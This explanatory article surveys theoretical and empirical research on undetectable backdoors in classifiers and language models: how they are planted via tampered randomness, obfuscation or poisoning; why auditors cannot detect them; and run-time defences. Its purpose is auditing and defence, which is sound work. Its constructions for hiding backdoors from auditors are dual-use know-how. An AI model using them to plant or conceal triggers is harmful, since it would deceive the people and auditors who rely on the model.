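- Backdoor draws examples from the same D and returns a tampered classifier h̃ together with a secret key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′.

With the two labels written as +1 and −1, the altered input must satisfy

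**distance(x, x′) ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)**

where γ is a small number fixed in advance. For the bank, x is a customer's application and x′ is the altered version.

These conditions define a backdoor but do not hide it. For that, let A be any efficient auditor that examines a classifier and either accepts or rejects it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such A and every distribution D,

**|Pr[A accepts h] − Pr[A accepts h̃]| ≤ negl(n)**

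The probabilities are over the random choices in training and in the audit. The number n is a security parameter, and a larger n makes the backdoor harder to find. The inputs must be longer than n bits. The term negl(n) stands for a negligible amount, one that eventually falls below 1/n^c for every fixed c as n grows. For example, 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n² is not.

The condition defines black-box undetectability if A has black-box access and white-box undetectability, which is much harder for a trainer to achieve, if A has white-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for an auditor who sees only averages over D, such as the error rate.

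A backdoor is undetectable only relative to an agreed training procedure, Train. The tampered classifier has to look like something Train would have produced, so a backdoor that is undetectable under one procedure may be easy to detect under another.

### What the definition does to an auditor's error rates

An auditor looking for backdoors can make two kinds of mistake. Let α be the probability of rejecting an honest model, and β the probability of accepting a backdoored one. The auditor then accepts honest models with probability 1 − α and backdoored models with probability β. Undetectability requires these two numbers to be almost equal:

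(1 − α) − β ≤ negl(n)

and therefore

**α + β ≥ 1 − negl(n)**

An auditor who ignores the model and tosses a coin has α = β = 1/2, so α + β = 1. No efficient auditor does more than negligibly better. An efficient auditor who rejects at most 5% of honest models must therefore accept at least 95% of backdoored ones, give or take a negligible amount. If an efficient auditor is sound (β = 0), it must reject all but a negligible share of honest models.

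Hiring more auditors does not help, because any efficient way of combining their verdicts is itself an efficient auditor. The verdict also carries almost no information about the trainer. Suppose that 1% of trainers tamper with their models. After an audit that ends in acceptance, the probability that the model is backdoored is

0.01β / (0.01β + 0.99(1 − α))

Because β is almost equal to 1 − α, the two cancel and the answer is still 1%. (The calculation assumes that the auditor accepts more than a negligible share of models.)

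The same inequality limits how well an auditor can verify local robustness. Suppose a training procedure, when run honestly, produces classifiers that are locally robust at every input. If the procedure has a white-box undetectable backdoor that works on every input, the backdoored classifiers have an adversarial example near every ordinary input, yet no efficient auditor can distinguish them from the robust ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness.

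Conversely, suppose an efficient, sound verifier can prove robustness up to distance γ for a noticeable share of the models that some procedure produces. It would never certify a model with a backdoor triggered by input changes within γ, so it would distinguish backdoored models from the procedure's normal ones. No white-box undetectable backdoor of this kind can then exist for that procedure. Training a network so that verifiers can prove its robustness is therefore a real defence, but only against input changes within the certified distance.

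The definition describes what happens as n grows and gives no figure for a network with a particular number of weights. Its error rates are averages over many training runs, so an auditor may still succeed on one model by chance, for instance by guessing the key, as long as the probability of this is negligible.

### Why the accuracy test still passes

The tampered classifier must be accurate to be undetectable, because an efficient auditor can measure accuracy. The definition does not state this requirement explicitly.

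Suppose honest classifiers fail on 1% of inputs from D and backdoored ones on 2%. An auditor could test 10,000 random inputs and reject any classifier with more than 150 failures. An honest classifier would fail about 100 times and a backdoored one about 200, so both α and β would be well below one in a thousand. That contradicts α + β ≥ 1 − negl(n). The same reasoning rules out any smaller gap that a polynomial number of samples can reveal. If honest models are accurate on D, then backdoored models must be too, and the altered inputs must make up a vanishing share of D.

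The bank's distributional guarantee is therefore true, and no better test of the same kind would overturn it.

The universal claim is still false. Suppose the backdoor works on every input, the classifier decides 99% of ordinary applications correctly, and the key-holder's slight changes do not affect the correct decision. The classifier is then wrong on 99% of the applications that the key-holder has altered.

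### Which models the 2022 theorems cover

The first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to every classifier but only to black-box auditors:

**If one-way functions exist, then every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable.**

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but almost all of cryptography depends on them. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing altered applications does not help someone who lacks the key make new ones. Catching ten customers with suspicious applications therefore does not help a bank find an eleventh.

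Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger result that even someone who reads the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. But an auditor with white-box access may still detect the tampering by noticing something in the network that training would not have put there, and could reject the network on those grounds without seeing it fail.

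The second theorem deals with white-box auditors, at the price of a much narrower class of models:

**If certain lattice problems are hard, then training with random Fourier features has a white-box undetectable backdoor for every distribution D.**

The random Fourier features method trains a network with one hidden layer by drawing that layer's weights at random, keeping them fixed, and fitting only the output layer to the data. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems in question involve finding short distances within the grid.

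The auditor in this theorem may see the architecture, the weights, the training data and even the random numbers that the trainer used. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so inspecting the data would not expose the backdoor. If each input has d numbers, the key-holder needs to change about d^ε of them to trigger the backdoor, where ε can be any positive constant. For d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, that is about 10 numbers.

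A companion result covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and random weights. It assumes that sparse PCA is computationally hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting that random-looking data varies slightly more along one direction that involves only a few coordinates. Goldwasser and colleagues relate it to the planted clique problem, which involves finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

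Both white-box results concern networks that are simple by current standards. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their constructions as a proof of concept because trainers of modern networks usually start from random weights and then adjust all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, a 2026 paper by Choudhary and colleagues, has since extended the scope by using sparse PCA to obtain a computational undetectability result for pre-trained image classifiers.

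The white-box lattice backdoor is also replicable, which means that an observer who has seen one altered input can work out how to alter any other. For the bank, one intercepted application could expose the whole scheme, but auditors working before deployment would have no such application to study.

### When the key gives its holder no advantage

An undetectable backdoor is useful to a dishonest trainer only if it lets the key-holder do something outsiders cannot. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper did not analyse this advantage. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the adversarial inputs found with the key to the best ones an efficient outsider can find. A strength above 1 means the key-holder does better.

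For the 2022 lattice-based backdoor, the strength is below 1. An outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than those the key provides. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that the backdoor needs far smaller changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples do, comparing its distance of about d^ε with the typical natural distance of about √d. A deliberate search can find adversarial examples closer than the typical distance.

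The finding leaves the undetectability theorem intact, but it changes what the theorem means for an audit. An outsider's attack on the backdoored networks must work about equally well on the honest ones, because otherwise an auditor could tell the two apart by running the attack and checking whether it succeeded. Honest networks of this class are therefore not robust either, and an auditor can prove it by producing a bad input. The universal claim is false with or without tampering, and the trainer is not the only one who can find bad inputs.

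The black-box theorem does not have this weakness. If the honest training procedure produces robust classifiers, non-replicability ensures that every ordinary input has bad inputs near it that only the key-holder can find.

### A backdoor that unlimited computation cannot reliably detect

Bogdanov and colleagues then construct a backdoor that does give its holder more power, in networks of any depth. It exploits a different kind of failure. Instead of a tiny change that reverses the output, the key-holder gets two distinct inputs that the network treats as almost identical:

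**‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ**

Here M(x) is a list of numbers that summarises the input, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance between two such lists. Systems that compare faces or search for similar images use such summaries and treat inputs with nearby summaries as alike, so a colliding pair could produce a false match.

The theorem covers networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a matrix of independent random numbers from a normal distribution. It turns n input numbers into a smaller number m, and training never changes it.
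- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a bounded factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

For every efficient training procedure that produces such networks, there is a tampered version whose models are close to the honest ones in total variation distance:

**distance between honest and backdoored models = Õ(√(m/n))**

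The tilde hides logarithmic factors. The distance refers to the full description of the model, including every weight, and the bound depends on no unproved assumption. No auditor, however much computing power it has, can exceed it:

**α + β ≥ 1 − Õ(√(m/n))**

If we ignore constants and logarithms, α + β would have to be at least 0.99 for a network with a million input numbers and a first layer of 100 neurons.

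This result is stronger than computational undetectability because it holds against unlimited computation, but weaker because the advantage it allows a test, √(m/n), is not negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a quick test, which adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, achieves an advantage of about this size. On a single model the test is nearly useless. But if a trainer delivered many independently trained models and had tampered with all of them, a difference of √(m/n) in a test's acceptance rate would start to show after roughly n/m models, or 10,000 in the example. If the advantage were negligible, no polynomial number of models would be enough.

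The three constraints exclude many familiar networks. A classifier with ten possible labels has to compress its data in a late layer, which the second constraint forbids. Language models normally break the first constraint because they learn their first layer from data. To show that the constraints still allow useful learning, Bogdanov and colleagues trained and tested a network on 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. A simple classifier applied to the network's summaries reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. With n = 784 and m = 256, √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little about how well the backdoor was hidden. The researchers leave the exact distance for particular sizes to future work.

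### What the trainer knows

Every backdoored network contains colliding pairs of the promised quality, and an auditor with unlimited computing power could find them by trying all the inputs. If honest networks usually lacked such pairs, this auditor could reliably tell the two kinds of network apart, but the theorem shows that they are too close for that. So an honest network also contains such pairs with probability at least 1 − Õ(√(m/n)).

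They exist even though nobody planted them, because the first layer maps an enormous number of possible inputs into a smaller space, where some must land very close together. The honest trainer does not know where they are and, under standard cryptographic assumptions, cannot efficiently find out, while the dishonest trainer knows because the network and the key were produced together.

Bogdanov and colleagues' proof also shows exactly what the weights reveal. Let N be the number of keys of the required strength that a given first layer contains, whether or not anyone knows them. Then

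**(likelihood of this layer from the dishonest trainer) / (likelihood from the honest trainer) = N / (average N over honest layers)**

The rest of the training is identical, so the same ratio applies to the whole network. Suppose again that 1% of trainers tamper. If an all-powerful auditor counts the keys and finds 2% more than average, the probability of tampering rises from 1% to about 1.02%. For most networks, the number of keys, N, is close to its average, so even a perfect count barely changes the probability of tampering.

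The two trainers could deliver identical files. Both copies would compute the same function, fail on the same inputs and contain the same keys, so any auditor would have to treat them alike. The only difference would be whether the trainer knows a key, which is a fact about the trainer's past, not a property of the function or the weights. Rice's theorem and the hardness results for verification concern questions whose answers the program determines, however hard those answers are to extract, but the program does not determine whether its trainer knows a key.

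A trainer can prove that they have a key by revealing a colliding pair, which anyone can check by running the network on the two inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using this to establish who trained a model. But no test of the finished network can prove that a trainer has no key, so an auditor who needs to know that must look at how the trainer made the model.

Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how far the key-holder's advantage extends in practice. They used single-layer networks with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs, planted a key in each, and ran three algorithms to search for competing pairs.

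| Outputs | Distance between the planted pair's outputs | Best distance found without the key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^−10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^−10 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^−10 | 0.13 |

The planted pairs are roughly 200 to 400 million times closer than the best alternatives. This is evidence that outsiders cannot easily match the key, at least with these algorithms. But the planted pairs are also far closer than any that an honest network of this size would contain, so an auditor with unlimited computing power could detect them by exhaustive search. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that statistical undetectability fails at this strength. They have not proved that efficient auditors would still miss the tampering, but they consider it plausible, and a standard statistical test of the weights in one such network found nothing unusual.

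### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks of any architecture, provided that the honest trainer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

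The theorem uses a specific form called indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two programs of equal size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. The result is:

**If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, then every training procedure that ends with this obfuscation step has a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.**

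This combines two properties that Goldwasser and colleagues had not achieved together. Kalavasis and colleagues also define backdoors for language models and extend the result to them. Because text cannot be changed by a tiny numerical amount, they also assume access to a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text.

This backdoor is unlikely to appear in practice soon, since Bogdanov and colleagues describe the constructions as inefficient and far from practical. They also note that even the networks without the backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits. An auditor could therefore refuse obfuscated models, and the theorem would no longer apply, because an obfuscated network would stand out among ordinary ones. The theorem therefore does not show that current language models can contain a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who reads their weights. It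 matters for auditing because it shows that the usefulness of white-box access depends on the form in which the developer supplies the model.

### Which assumptions the results depend on

Apart from the statistical closeness that Bogdanov and colleagues prove, all these results depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. AI systems weakened several cryptographic schemes and assumptions in the second half of 2026, so it matters which assumptions the theorems use.

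| Result | Assumption | Do the 2026 findings affect it? | If P = NP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box backdoor in any classifier | One-way functions exist | No | Assumption fails, but a simpler backdoor still escapes black-box tests |
| White-box backdoor with random Fourier features | Problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, even for quantum computers | No | Assumption fails |
| White-box backdoor in random ReLU networks | Sparse PCA is hard | No reported effect | Assumption fails |
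| White-box backdoor in obfuscated networks | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Unclear | Assumption fails |
| Deep networks: honest and backdoored models are close | None | No | Still true |
| Deep networks: outsiders cannot find colliding pairs | Worst-case lattice problems are hard | No | Assumption fails |

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and are unrelated to a set of lattice papers that Anthropic released on 30 November.

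Those papers are more relevant to the backdoor theorems. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), which reports an assessment by independent cryptographers, Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential. Structured lattices have extra regularity that makes encryption more efficient. The algorithm does not work on unstructured lattices, and other results in the papers strengthen the theoretical case for those. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic likewise expresses less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones.

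Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two problems is hard for quantum computers on arbitrary lattices, with no special structure: estimating the length of the shortest vector, or finding a full set of nearly shortest vectors. Bogdanov and colleagues also rely on general lattice problems, so the new algorithm contradicts neither assumption. Even a quasi-polynomial attack on arbitrary lattices would not contradict the 2022 assumption, which rules out only polynomial-time attacks, but it would make the backdoor much less secure in practice.

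Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack would matter only if there were quantum computers at least as large as the Earth. He also argued that we should encourage attempts by the best AI models to break cryptography, because surviving them makes a scheme trustworthy. The assumptions behind the backdoor theorems likewise gain support each time a serious attack fails.

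The assumption that one-way functions exist is harder to refute, because it requires only that some function be one-way. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that its Mythos model took 60 hours to find an attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a candidate digital signature scheme. A trainer who had relied on HAWK could switch to another scheme, and the theorem would still hold, because only an attack on every candidate at once would refute its assumption.

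The obfuscation result is less certain because the known candidates for indistinguishability obfuscation depend on further assumptions. OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the schemes they weakened, so outsiders cannot check whether those assumptions are affected.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof refuting the exponential time hypothesis. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the hypothesis held that no algorithm can solve the satisfiability problem 3-SAT in subexponential time. The new algorithm is subexponential but not polynomial, so it does not settle whether P equals NP. It also does not contradict the backdoor theorems, which only need to rule out polynomial-time attacks.

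Faster attacks could still make a backdoor harder to fit into a real model. If the best attack on some backdoor took 2^n steps, n = 128 would be ample. If a new attack took only 2^√n steps, the trainer would need n = 16,384 for the same protection. Inputs must be longer than n bits, so the backdoor might not fit in a classifier with short inputs.

### If P = NP

A proof that P = NP would do much more damage. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to the equation f(x) = y when f is easy to compute, so if P equalled NP, anyone could also find a solution in polynomial time. One-way functions would then not exist, and the lattice and sparse PCA assumptions would fail too. (The converse does not hold. Even if P and NP differ, cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, and P ≠ NP guarantees only that some cases are hard.)

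White-box auditors would gain the most. They could search efficiently for a key to any known type of backdoor, because a key is short and anyone who has one can check that it works. If honest models contain no such key, finding one would expose tampering. Since verifying ReLU networks would also take polynomial time, auditors could look for failures directly, whether or not a backdoor caused them.

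Black-box auditors would be almost as badly off as before. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simple backdoor that uses no cryptography and that a given query triggers with probability 2^−n. Until a query triggers it, every answer matches the original model's, so q queries reveal the difference with probability at most q × 2^−n. For n = 128, the queries are about as unlikely to reveal it as random tests are to find the toy model's one bad string. Faster computation would not help, because the auditor lacks information. Reading the weights would reveal this particular backdoor.

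Part of the statistical result would also still hold. Honest and backdoored networks would be as close as before, so an auditor still could not tell whether the trainer had planted a key. But outsiders could now find colliding pairs, so the trainer's knowledge would no longer be an advantage. An auditor could find such a pair in either kind of network, which would disprove the universal claim that no two inputs collide.

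How much of this would matter in practice depends on how efficient the algorithm is, as Knodel (2026) notes about the effect of P = NP on cryptography in *How to Respond Not if but When*. A method that took n^100 steps would be polynomial, but for n = 128 it would need more than 10^210 steps, too many for any auditor to run.

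## Checking one input at a time

No efficient auditor can recognise a well-hidden backdoor by examining the model alone, but an auditor who stays involved after release also sees the inputs that people submit. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore asked whether a given input is a trigger, rather than whether the model contains a backdoor. The bank would then need to determine whether an untampered classifier would have given the same answer on the one application in front of it, instead of searching all conceivable applications for one that fools its classifier.

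### The game

The researchers, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, define the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. Let F be a class of functions that assign 0 or 1 to every string of n bits, such as all the functions that a network of one fixed design can compute. The game then runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over the inputs and an original function f from F.
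2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses an altered function f* from F.
4. A coin flip decides what the defender receives, which is either f with a fresh random input x from D, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The altered function must satisfy

**Pr over x drawn from D [ f\*(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε, and f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*)**

The defender wins by accepting the original pair or rejecting the altered one, or if f* breaks these conditions. The defender has white-box access and can draw further random inputs from D, and the attacker knows the defender's method. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method for winning with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

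In this game, ε limits the attacker, so a small ε helps the defender, whereas in sampling a small ε required many samples to certify. The defender's chance of losing, δ, is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, so guessing by coin toss gives δ = 1/2.

### Why chance must pick the trigger

Christiano and colleagues use a very simple class of functions to show what would happen if the attacker could pick the trigger. For each string s, let 1ₛ be the function that outputs 1 on s and 0 on every other string. The 128-bit toy model behaves like one of these functions if an output of 1 means a wrong approval. Let F contain all such functions, and let D be the uniform distribution.

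An attacker who controls the trigger can pick a random string x* and let f output 1 only on x*, then let f* output 1 only on some other random string. The two functions differ on just two strings. Whichever pair the defender receives, it consists of a function with one random special string and an independent random input, so no method can distinguish the two cases better than random guessing. In effect, the attacker has removed a bad string from f instead of adding one, and the defender cannot tell which function is the original.

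Under the actual rules, the attacker must fix f = 1ₛ before the trigger x* is drawn at random. The trigger almost never equals s, so f outputs 0 on it and f* must output 1. The only function in the class that outputs 1 on x* is the one whose special string is x*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input, and will lose with probability only 2^−128. Random testing would almost never find the special string, but this defender recognises it when someone submits it.

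### The VC-dimension theorem

For larger classes, the outcome depends on the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class in the example has VC dimension 1, because none of its functions outputs 1 on two different strings. The VC dimension of neural networks is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

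Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

**max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))**

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". The proof gives explicit constants. If d is the VC dimension, some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no defender can guarantee more than the larger of 1/2 and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, this gives:

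| Share of inputs the attacker may change (ε) | Confidence some defender achieves | Confidence no defender can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−9 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 10^−8 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 10^−7 | 50% | 95% |
| 10^−5 | 50% | 50% |

At ε = 10^−9, the best defender loses between 0.05% and 1.5% of games, so the error is on the order of 10^−3. At ε = 10^−5, the best defender cannot guarantee better than chance.

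The second case is hopeless because the class contains too many functions. With a VC dimension of a million, there are a million inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker can let D be uniform over these inputs, label them at random, then reverse the trigger's label. This changes one input in a million, well within the limit of 10^−5. The result is also a random labelling in the class, so nothing distinguishes it from an original function.

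### Predicting what the original would have answered

A defender who knew the original function's answer to the given input could simply compare it with the answer the received function gives. The winning method tries to predict that answer. It relies on a 1994 result by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, who found a way to predict the label of a random input from m − 1 random labelled examples with an error rate of at most d/m. The defender does the following:

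1. Draw m − 1 inputs from D, with m about 1/(5ε), and label them with the received function.
2. Use these examples to predict the label of the given input.
3. Repeat with fresh examples many times and take a majority vote.
4. Reject if the vote disagrees with the received function's own answer.

The defender can use only a limited number of examples, because the labels may come from the altered function f*. f and f* differ on each example with probability at most ε, so a batch of this size includes an example where they differ at most one time in five. When it includes none, every label matches f, and the defender is in effect learning the original function. A larger batch would improve the predictions but would be more likely to include labels the attacker changed, which the learner would treat as normal behaviour.

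Voting makes the harm from contaminated batches negligible. With r votes, the chance that a quarter or more of the batches are contaminated is at most e^(−r/200). Voting does not remove the predictor's own errors, because the predictor may make the same mistake on the given input every time. For d = 10^6 and ε = 10^−9, each batch has about 200 million examples and the predictor errs on at most 0.5% of random inputs. By the proof, this error bound implies at most 1% false alarms and 2% misses, which average to the 1.5% in the table.

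This argument also requires a random trigger, because the error rate of d/m is an average over inputs drawn from D. An attacker who could choose the trigger would choose an input that the predictor gets wrong.

### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method achieves any desired confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below 1 divided by some fixed polynomial in n and 1/δ.

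A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a close approximation. Such an algorithm can replace the slow predictor, so

**every efficiently PAC-learnable class is efficiently defendable**

The proof uses slightly more than 200 ln(1/δ) votes, or 922 when δ is 1%. A defender could train these 922 approximations once and then run all of them on each new input.

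This result does not cover neural networks in general. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory (2025)* describes a result by Naor and Reingold on circuits with five layers of majority gates, which are simple artificial neurons that output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. If factoring certain large numbers is hard, some of these circuits compute pseudorandom functions, which look random to anyone without the key, so no efficient algorithm can learn them. Naor and Reingold's result concerns the hardest functions such networks can represent, and the functions that training actually produces may be much easier to learn.

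For general circuits, efficient defence is impossible under cryptographic assumptions:

**If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable.**

In the proof, the original circuit computes a pseudorandom function with a secret key, and the altered circuit is the same except that it gives the opposite answer on the trigger. Obfuscation hides this special case in the code. The defender can see the circuit's answer on the given input, but cannot tell whether it is correct without the key. So no polynomial-time defender can win with probability more than negligibly above one half.

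The defender's only obstacle is the time limit. If a million bits are enough to describe any circuit in the class, the class has VC dimension at most a million. With 128-bit inputs and one altered string, a defender with unlimited time would then lose fewer than one game in 10^31.

ARC notes that circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, so no efficient run-time check can work for every network. The theorem does not rule out a check that works for the networks that ordinary training produces, or for a restricted class. Christiano and colleagues single out one such class, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of n. Under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits, but the paper leaves open whether they are efficiently defendable.

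### A check that costs one evaluation

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree evaluates an input by checking one bit at a time and moving left or right until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. For trees with a limited number of leaves and a uniform distribution over inputs, the defender only has to count the different bits the tree checked and reject the input if there were too many.

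For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a target error δ of 1%, the rule is to reject any input that reaches its leaf after 17 or more questions. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 17 or more with probability at most 2^−17. With at most 1,000 such leaves, the original tree sends fewer than 1% of random inputs that deep.

An altered tree cannot avoid this rule if ε is below 10^−10. Suppose the trigger reached its leaf within 16 questions in both the original and the altered tree. The two paths together would then depend on at most 32 bits, and every input that matched the trigger on those bits would reach the same two leaves and get different answers from the two trees. At least 2^−32 of all inputs, or about 2.3 × 10^−10, would match, which is more than the attacker may change. At least one of the paths must therefore be longer than 16 questions, and because the trigger is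 random, it is almost always the path in the altered tree.

This check takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues call it a "mechanistic" defence because it examines how the function computed its answer instead of learning a second function to compare it with. They would like similar defences for richer classes, but the obvious generalisation, looking for values inside a circuit that rarely occur together, fails. Thomas Read found a pair of logical formulas that differ on only one input, yet at every step of the altered formula, each combination of incoming values occurs on at least one in eight random inputs. A defender checking individual steps would therefore find no rare combination on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form does expose one, which suggests that a defender might need to simplify the code first.

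### What an auditor gets

With a run-time check, an auditor can make a claim about the deployed system, which consists of the model, the detector and a rule for handling flagged inputs, such as sending them to a loan officer. The auditor does not certify the model itself, which may well contain a backdoor. The claim holds only while the detector is running, and only if an alarm arrives before anyone acts on the model's answer.

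Half of the game's rounds involve a trigger, so an auditor has to work out what its error rates imply when triggers are rarer. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, one of which is a trigger, and the detector has the 1% false-alarm rate and 2% miss rate from the proof. It would flag about 10,000 ordinary queries a day, and would very probably flag the trigger too. A flagged query would have about one chance in 10,000 of being the trigger. The check is useful if flagged queries are easy to examine again, but the bank could not treat every alarm as evidence of fraud.

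The auditor also has to know that ε is small, but cannot measure it without the original function. A bound on the failure rate can replace that measurement only if the original almost never fails. If an original loan classifier misclassifies 1% of applications, an altered one could misclassify a different 1%. The two would then have the same failure rate but give different answers on 2% of applications, and the theorem would offer no protection.

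### Detectors for real networks

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that avoids learning from scratch. The defender picks a random function close to the received one, with closer functions more likely, and checks whether the two functions agree on the current input. The guarantee is only a logarithmic factor weaker than that of voting. They suggest approximating this method in practice by making small random changes to a network's weights.

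In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) built a working detector on a similar idea. They sample many slightly altered copies of a network and record how the copies' errors vary on a small set of trusted inputs. On an ordinary new input, the errors tend to rise and fall with those on the trusted inputs, because the network processes both in similar ways. An input with a trigger uses other parts of the network, so the errors on it follow a different pattern.

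Keenan and colleagues tested detectors on image classifiers using a score that rises when a detector blocks triggers and falls when it mishandles ordinary inputs. A detector that does nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, their best detector for inputs arriving one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. When only 0.1% carried it, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set the alarm threshold wherever it gave the best result, which an auditor who has never seen a trigger cannot do.

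On language models with up to 8 billion parameters, the detector's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every backdoor tested. One model had been trained further to make triggers look normal to detectors that read internal activations. The best of those detectors scored 0.91 on it, while the new one scored 1.00. This kind of hiding is much weaker than the cryptographic obfuscation in the circuit theorem, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorem. The method needs much more computation per input than competing methods, and it needs trusted examples that the model is known to process normally. It also flags unfamiliar but harmless inputs, which would cause more false alarms in a service whose traffic changes.

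Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a wide range of detectors based on models' internal features. Some worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks, and the researchers considered the approach unready for high-stakes use. *SpecGuard (2026)* instead compares the model's behaviour on each query with that of a second, clean model. This removes the need to guess what a trigger looks like, but it requires a model known to be clean. Run-time monitors also leave the backdoor in place, and *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning (2025)*, a survey, warns that triggers made of several scattered parts can evade them. It recommends using monitors alongside other defences.

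### Backdoors planted through training data

The circuit theorem lets the attacker write the altered function directly, but many real attackers could only add bad examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that these attackers are much more limited. Suppose the rule that decides which inputs are triggers affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, then the training procedure has learned the rule from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers can learn it by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to plant a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

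Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was 512 or more. Under a hard rule, the answer depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The table gives accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Random guessing would score 50%.

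| Secret rule | Backdoored model follows the rule | Defender predicts the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum of all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the models partly memorised the training examples but did not generalise to new lists. The attack and the defence failed together, as the theorem predicts.

This helps the bank if the trainer is honest and an outsider has tampered with the data, but not if the trainer is dishonest and alters the weights directly. The defender also needs labelled triggers, which an auditor may not have before the first attack. Kaneko tried to obtain them with an existing tool that guesses triggers from the backdoored model. When the trigger was one or two phrases, the guesses were as useful as true labels. When ten phrases had to appear together, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

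### Attackers who choose their triggers

In Christiano and colleagues' game, the trigger is an ordinary input drawn at random from D. This fits a trainer who takes a bribe to have one particular customer's application approved, if the customer fills in the form truthfully and the trainer had no say in who the customer would be. It does not fit the trainer in the original loan example, who sells customers a small change to make to their applications, because the trainer chose the change and the changed applications are not draws from D. The voting method might still catch these applications, since a classifier learned from ordinary applications may ignore the change, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Goldwasser and colleagues offer a separate defence against small changes, which averages the model's answers over random variations of the input.

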